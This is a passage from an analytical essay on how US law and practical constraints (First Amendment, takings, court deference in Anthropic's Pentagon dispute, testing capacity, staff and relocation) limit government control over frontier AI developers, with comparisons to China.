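The argument from function seems stronger for the weights themselves, but whether they are speech remains an open question. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system that licenses weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech.

The Supreme Court described procedural protections against censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board. The censor had to bear the burden of proof and go to court promptly, and could hold a film back only briefly before a judge decided. If similar rules applied to model weights, an agency might have 30 days either to approve a release or to ask a judge to block it, and might have to show the judge why the model was dangerous.

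Protections of this kind would help a regulator, because if Congress left them out and a court later decided that weights were speech, the court could strike down the whole licensing system. They would also make it harder for officials to punish a company by delaying its application, which is a danger whether or not weights are speech. The drawback is that the government would have to prove its case quickly, perhaps with classified evidence, to a judge with no technical training.

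Mark and Scher are more confident about licensing. They think approval requirements would probably survive even if weights were speech, because courts allow an "administrative" prior restraint when the licensing procedure protects the applicant. In practice this is close to Vagle's view, since the law's survival would depend on its procedures. But if weights are unprotected, as Mark and Scher read the law, the First Amendment might not block a licence with no deadline or appeal, which Vagle's approach would rule out from the start. A final bill that sets a deadline, puts the burden of proof on the agency and requires a quick court decision would be better evidence of ordinary regulation than anything in its preamble.

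Secrecy orders on research would face a much higher legal barrier than licences for models. Mark and Scher call such orders a "classic" prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but courts have seldom tested its secrecy rules.

Free-speech law could limit even the mildest measures. California requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. Lawfare reports that on 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case is on appeal. A victory for xAI would threaten public disclosure requirements more than confidential reporting to officials, which doesn't make a company speak to the public. Legislators might then prefer confidential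 reporting, and outsiders would see less of what the state knew.

### Paying for what the state takes

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide test data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property too, so secret model weights would probably qualify.

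Under the same case, the government can sometimes avoid the duty to pay. Monsanto had no claim for data that it submitted knowing officials could use or disclose it, but it did have one where the law had promised confidentiality. Congress could try to use this rule by requiring companies to hand over a copy of a model's weights before selling it. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) makes that riskier. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit given in exchange. A company that had to surrender its weights under a law such as S. 2938, the Senate bill on AI testing, could rely on *Horne*, while the government would rely on *Monsanto*.

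The right to compensation allows a state to take control if it pays, so it is a strong barrier to state ownership of a developer but a weak one to government custody of model weights. Buying a leading developer would cost an enormous sum, and Congress would have to debate the spending in public. A copy of the weights might cost much less, because the company could keep selling the model and might be able to prove only a small loss.

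### How far judges defer

The two courts that reviewed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk treated the government's security claims very differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic notice and a hearing, retaliated against it, and misused the statute, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Lin accepted that judges owe officials deference on security, but still compared the government's stated reason with what officials had said and done at the time. The Pentagon's case depended on a four-page memo dated after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

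Lin had already blocked the government's actions in March, the month of the formal designation, so a court can move fast when a judge is convinced. She also had unusually good evidence because officials had attacked Anthropic in public, and a more discreet department would have left much less of it.

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while that case went on. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court asked only whether the Pentagon's decision was reasonable. It also resolved unclear wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department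 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The dissenting judge would have required evidence of malicious intent.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the majority excused the lack of a proper hearing because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The majority also found that the Pentagon had made a purchasing decision because contract talks failed, not because Anthropic had criticized it, while another court treated the same events as retaliation.

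If the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and adopts the dissent's reading, officials will need proof of bad intent before they can use this law against an uncooperative developer. If the court declines to rehear the case and the Supreme Court does not intervene, a company could challenge officials' use of the law only by showing that their decision was unreasonable.

### China's weaker legal check

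Chinese law also lets companies sue government agencies, but the courts follow the leadership of the Communist Party. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist Western ideas such as judicial independence. The Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. The Data Security Law of 2021 makes security review decisions final, so a company could not challenge them in court.

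The limits on Beijing are therefore mostly practical. Officials want Chinese developers to catch up with American ones, and they eased a campaign against internet companies in 2022 and 2023 after growth slowed. If an AI company won a lawsuit against the internet regulator, that would be evidence of a new limit. The lack of such a win is only weak evidence that no limit exists, because companies rarely bring such cases.

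### Can the state do the work?

CAISI, the American testing body, had finished just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, 21 months after its first agreements with developers, or about two a month. At its present budget of roughly $10 million a year, it could have spent at most about $440,000 on each, even if it did nothing else. China's filing system processes about 25 times as many services a month, partly because provincial offices do much of the testing.

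Suppose that six American developers each submitted a new model every two months. CAISI would receive 36 models a year and test about 23. After a year, 13 would be waiting, and a developer joining the queue would wait about seven months. This backlog would restrain the state only if developers could sell a model once officials missed the deadline. Otherwise, it would block releases.

Holding a model takes much less capacity than testing everyone's. Suppose that one copy of a trillion-weight model, running on 32 H100 chips, produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, and that 50,000 officials each use a million tokens a day. The government would need:

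(50,000 × 1,000,000) ÷ (5,000 × 86,400) ≈ 116 copies, or about 3,700 chips

Renting those chips at $2 an hour would cost about $65 million a year. They would draw less than 5 megawatts, little enough to hide inside an existing military site. Contract notices and building work on a classified facility would be easier to detect than the power use.

The main obstacle is building the next model, since a 90-day run on 100,000 rented chips would cost about $432 million before salaries and failed experiments. Hardware may be less scarce than it was. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice is meant for science, so the announcement is weak evidence that the government plans to compete with the developers. Reserving most of the machine for a single large language model would be much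 stronger evidence.

A state that controlled the compute would also need people who know how to use it. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, describes training as work without a reliable recipe, in which results depend on a few researchers' judgement and a good deal of luck. Meta hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't caught up by early 2026. Most federal civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories and can pay more, so a serious recruitment drive might appear there first. A bill exempting AI specialists from federal pay limits would be another early sign.

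### Would the staff stay?

jhallard follows an invented takeover to its end. Officials force a developer to remove a model's refusals, and employees begin to work more slowly. A few senior researchers leave, investors lose confidence, and the government offers guarantees in return for board seats and more oversight. It ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. The argument is plausible for a single company with strong rivals. It is weaker if officials control every American developer, because the people who resign would have nowhere comparable to work without leaving the country.

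The record of staff protests is mixed. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, around a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract end. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to join Microsoft. Altman was back within days. The employees had leverage because they could work elsewhere and OpenAI could not function without them.

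According to thezvi, 600 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2026 opposing a Pentagon contract. The company signed the contract anyway, and the protesters neither went on strike nor quit. Signing a letter is easy, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of resistance. Losing five people who know how to carry out the next training run could matter more than hundreds of signatures from people who stay.

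Staff may also lose leverage as models take over more research, much as Davidson and colleagues fear that soldiers and civil servants will.

A state worried about losing AI researchers could make it harder for them to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. American researchers can still move freely between employers, and California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A travel rule for staff with security clearances, or a federal ban on moving to foreign laboratories, would show that officials saw control over staff as part of their control over AI.

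### Could a company leave?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks a frontier developer probably couldn't move out of the United States against the government's wishes. To become independent, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and weights. Without a vote in Congress, the president can add items to the export control list and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze transactions with foreigners. Smugglers move chips a few thousand at a time, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. Every large bank, shipping company and cloud provider that helped would risk punishment.

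An AI company could leave its assets behind and start again abroad, since its staff could still leave with their own savings. But it would need chips, and Washington could press manufacturers not to supply them by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment. Redwood Research concludes that threats to relocate are a poor bargaining tool and that stopping a departure would be much easier than nationalizing the company.

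A developer's ability to move abroad could limit state control. One barrier to moving became lower in November 2026, when the licence requirement for exporting closed weights formally ended. Officials could cite fear of theft or of China to justify bringing the requirement back, but it would also let them veto a developer's move. Their reaction to a small step, such as a company shifting its next training run to Norway or the Gulf, would test this limit better than a threat to leave.

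Developers that stay depend on the government in other ways. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon's label could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Data centres also need permits and power connections. Like Nvidia, which needs export licences, developers therefore have a reason to give way before officials issue an order that a court could review.

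The state also depends on developers, which gives them some bargaining power. While the Pentagon was banning contractors from using Claude, it required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months. That bargaining power lasts only until the department has a replacement, and contracts with other developers help it get one sooner. Federal loan guarantees for a developer's chips would shift the balance further towards the state, especially if they came with a board seat or a veto.
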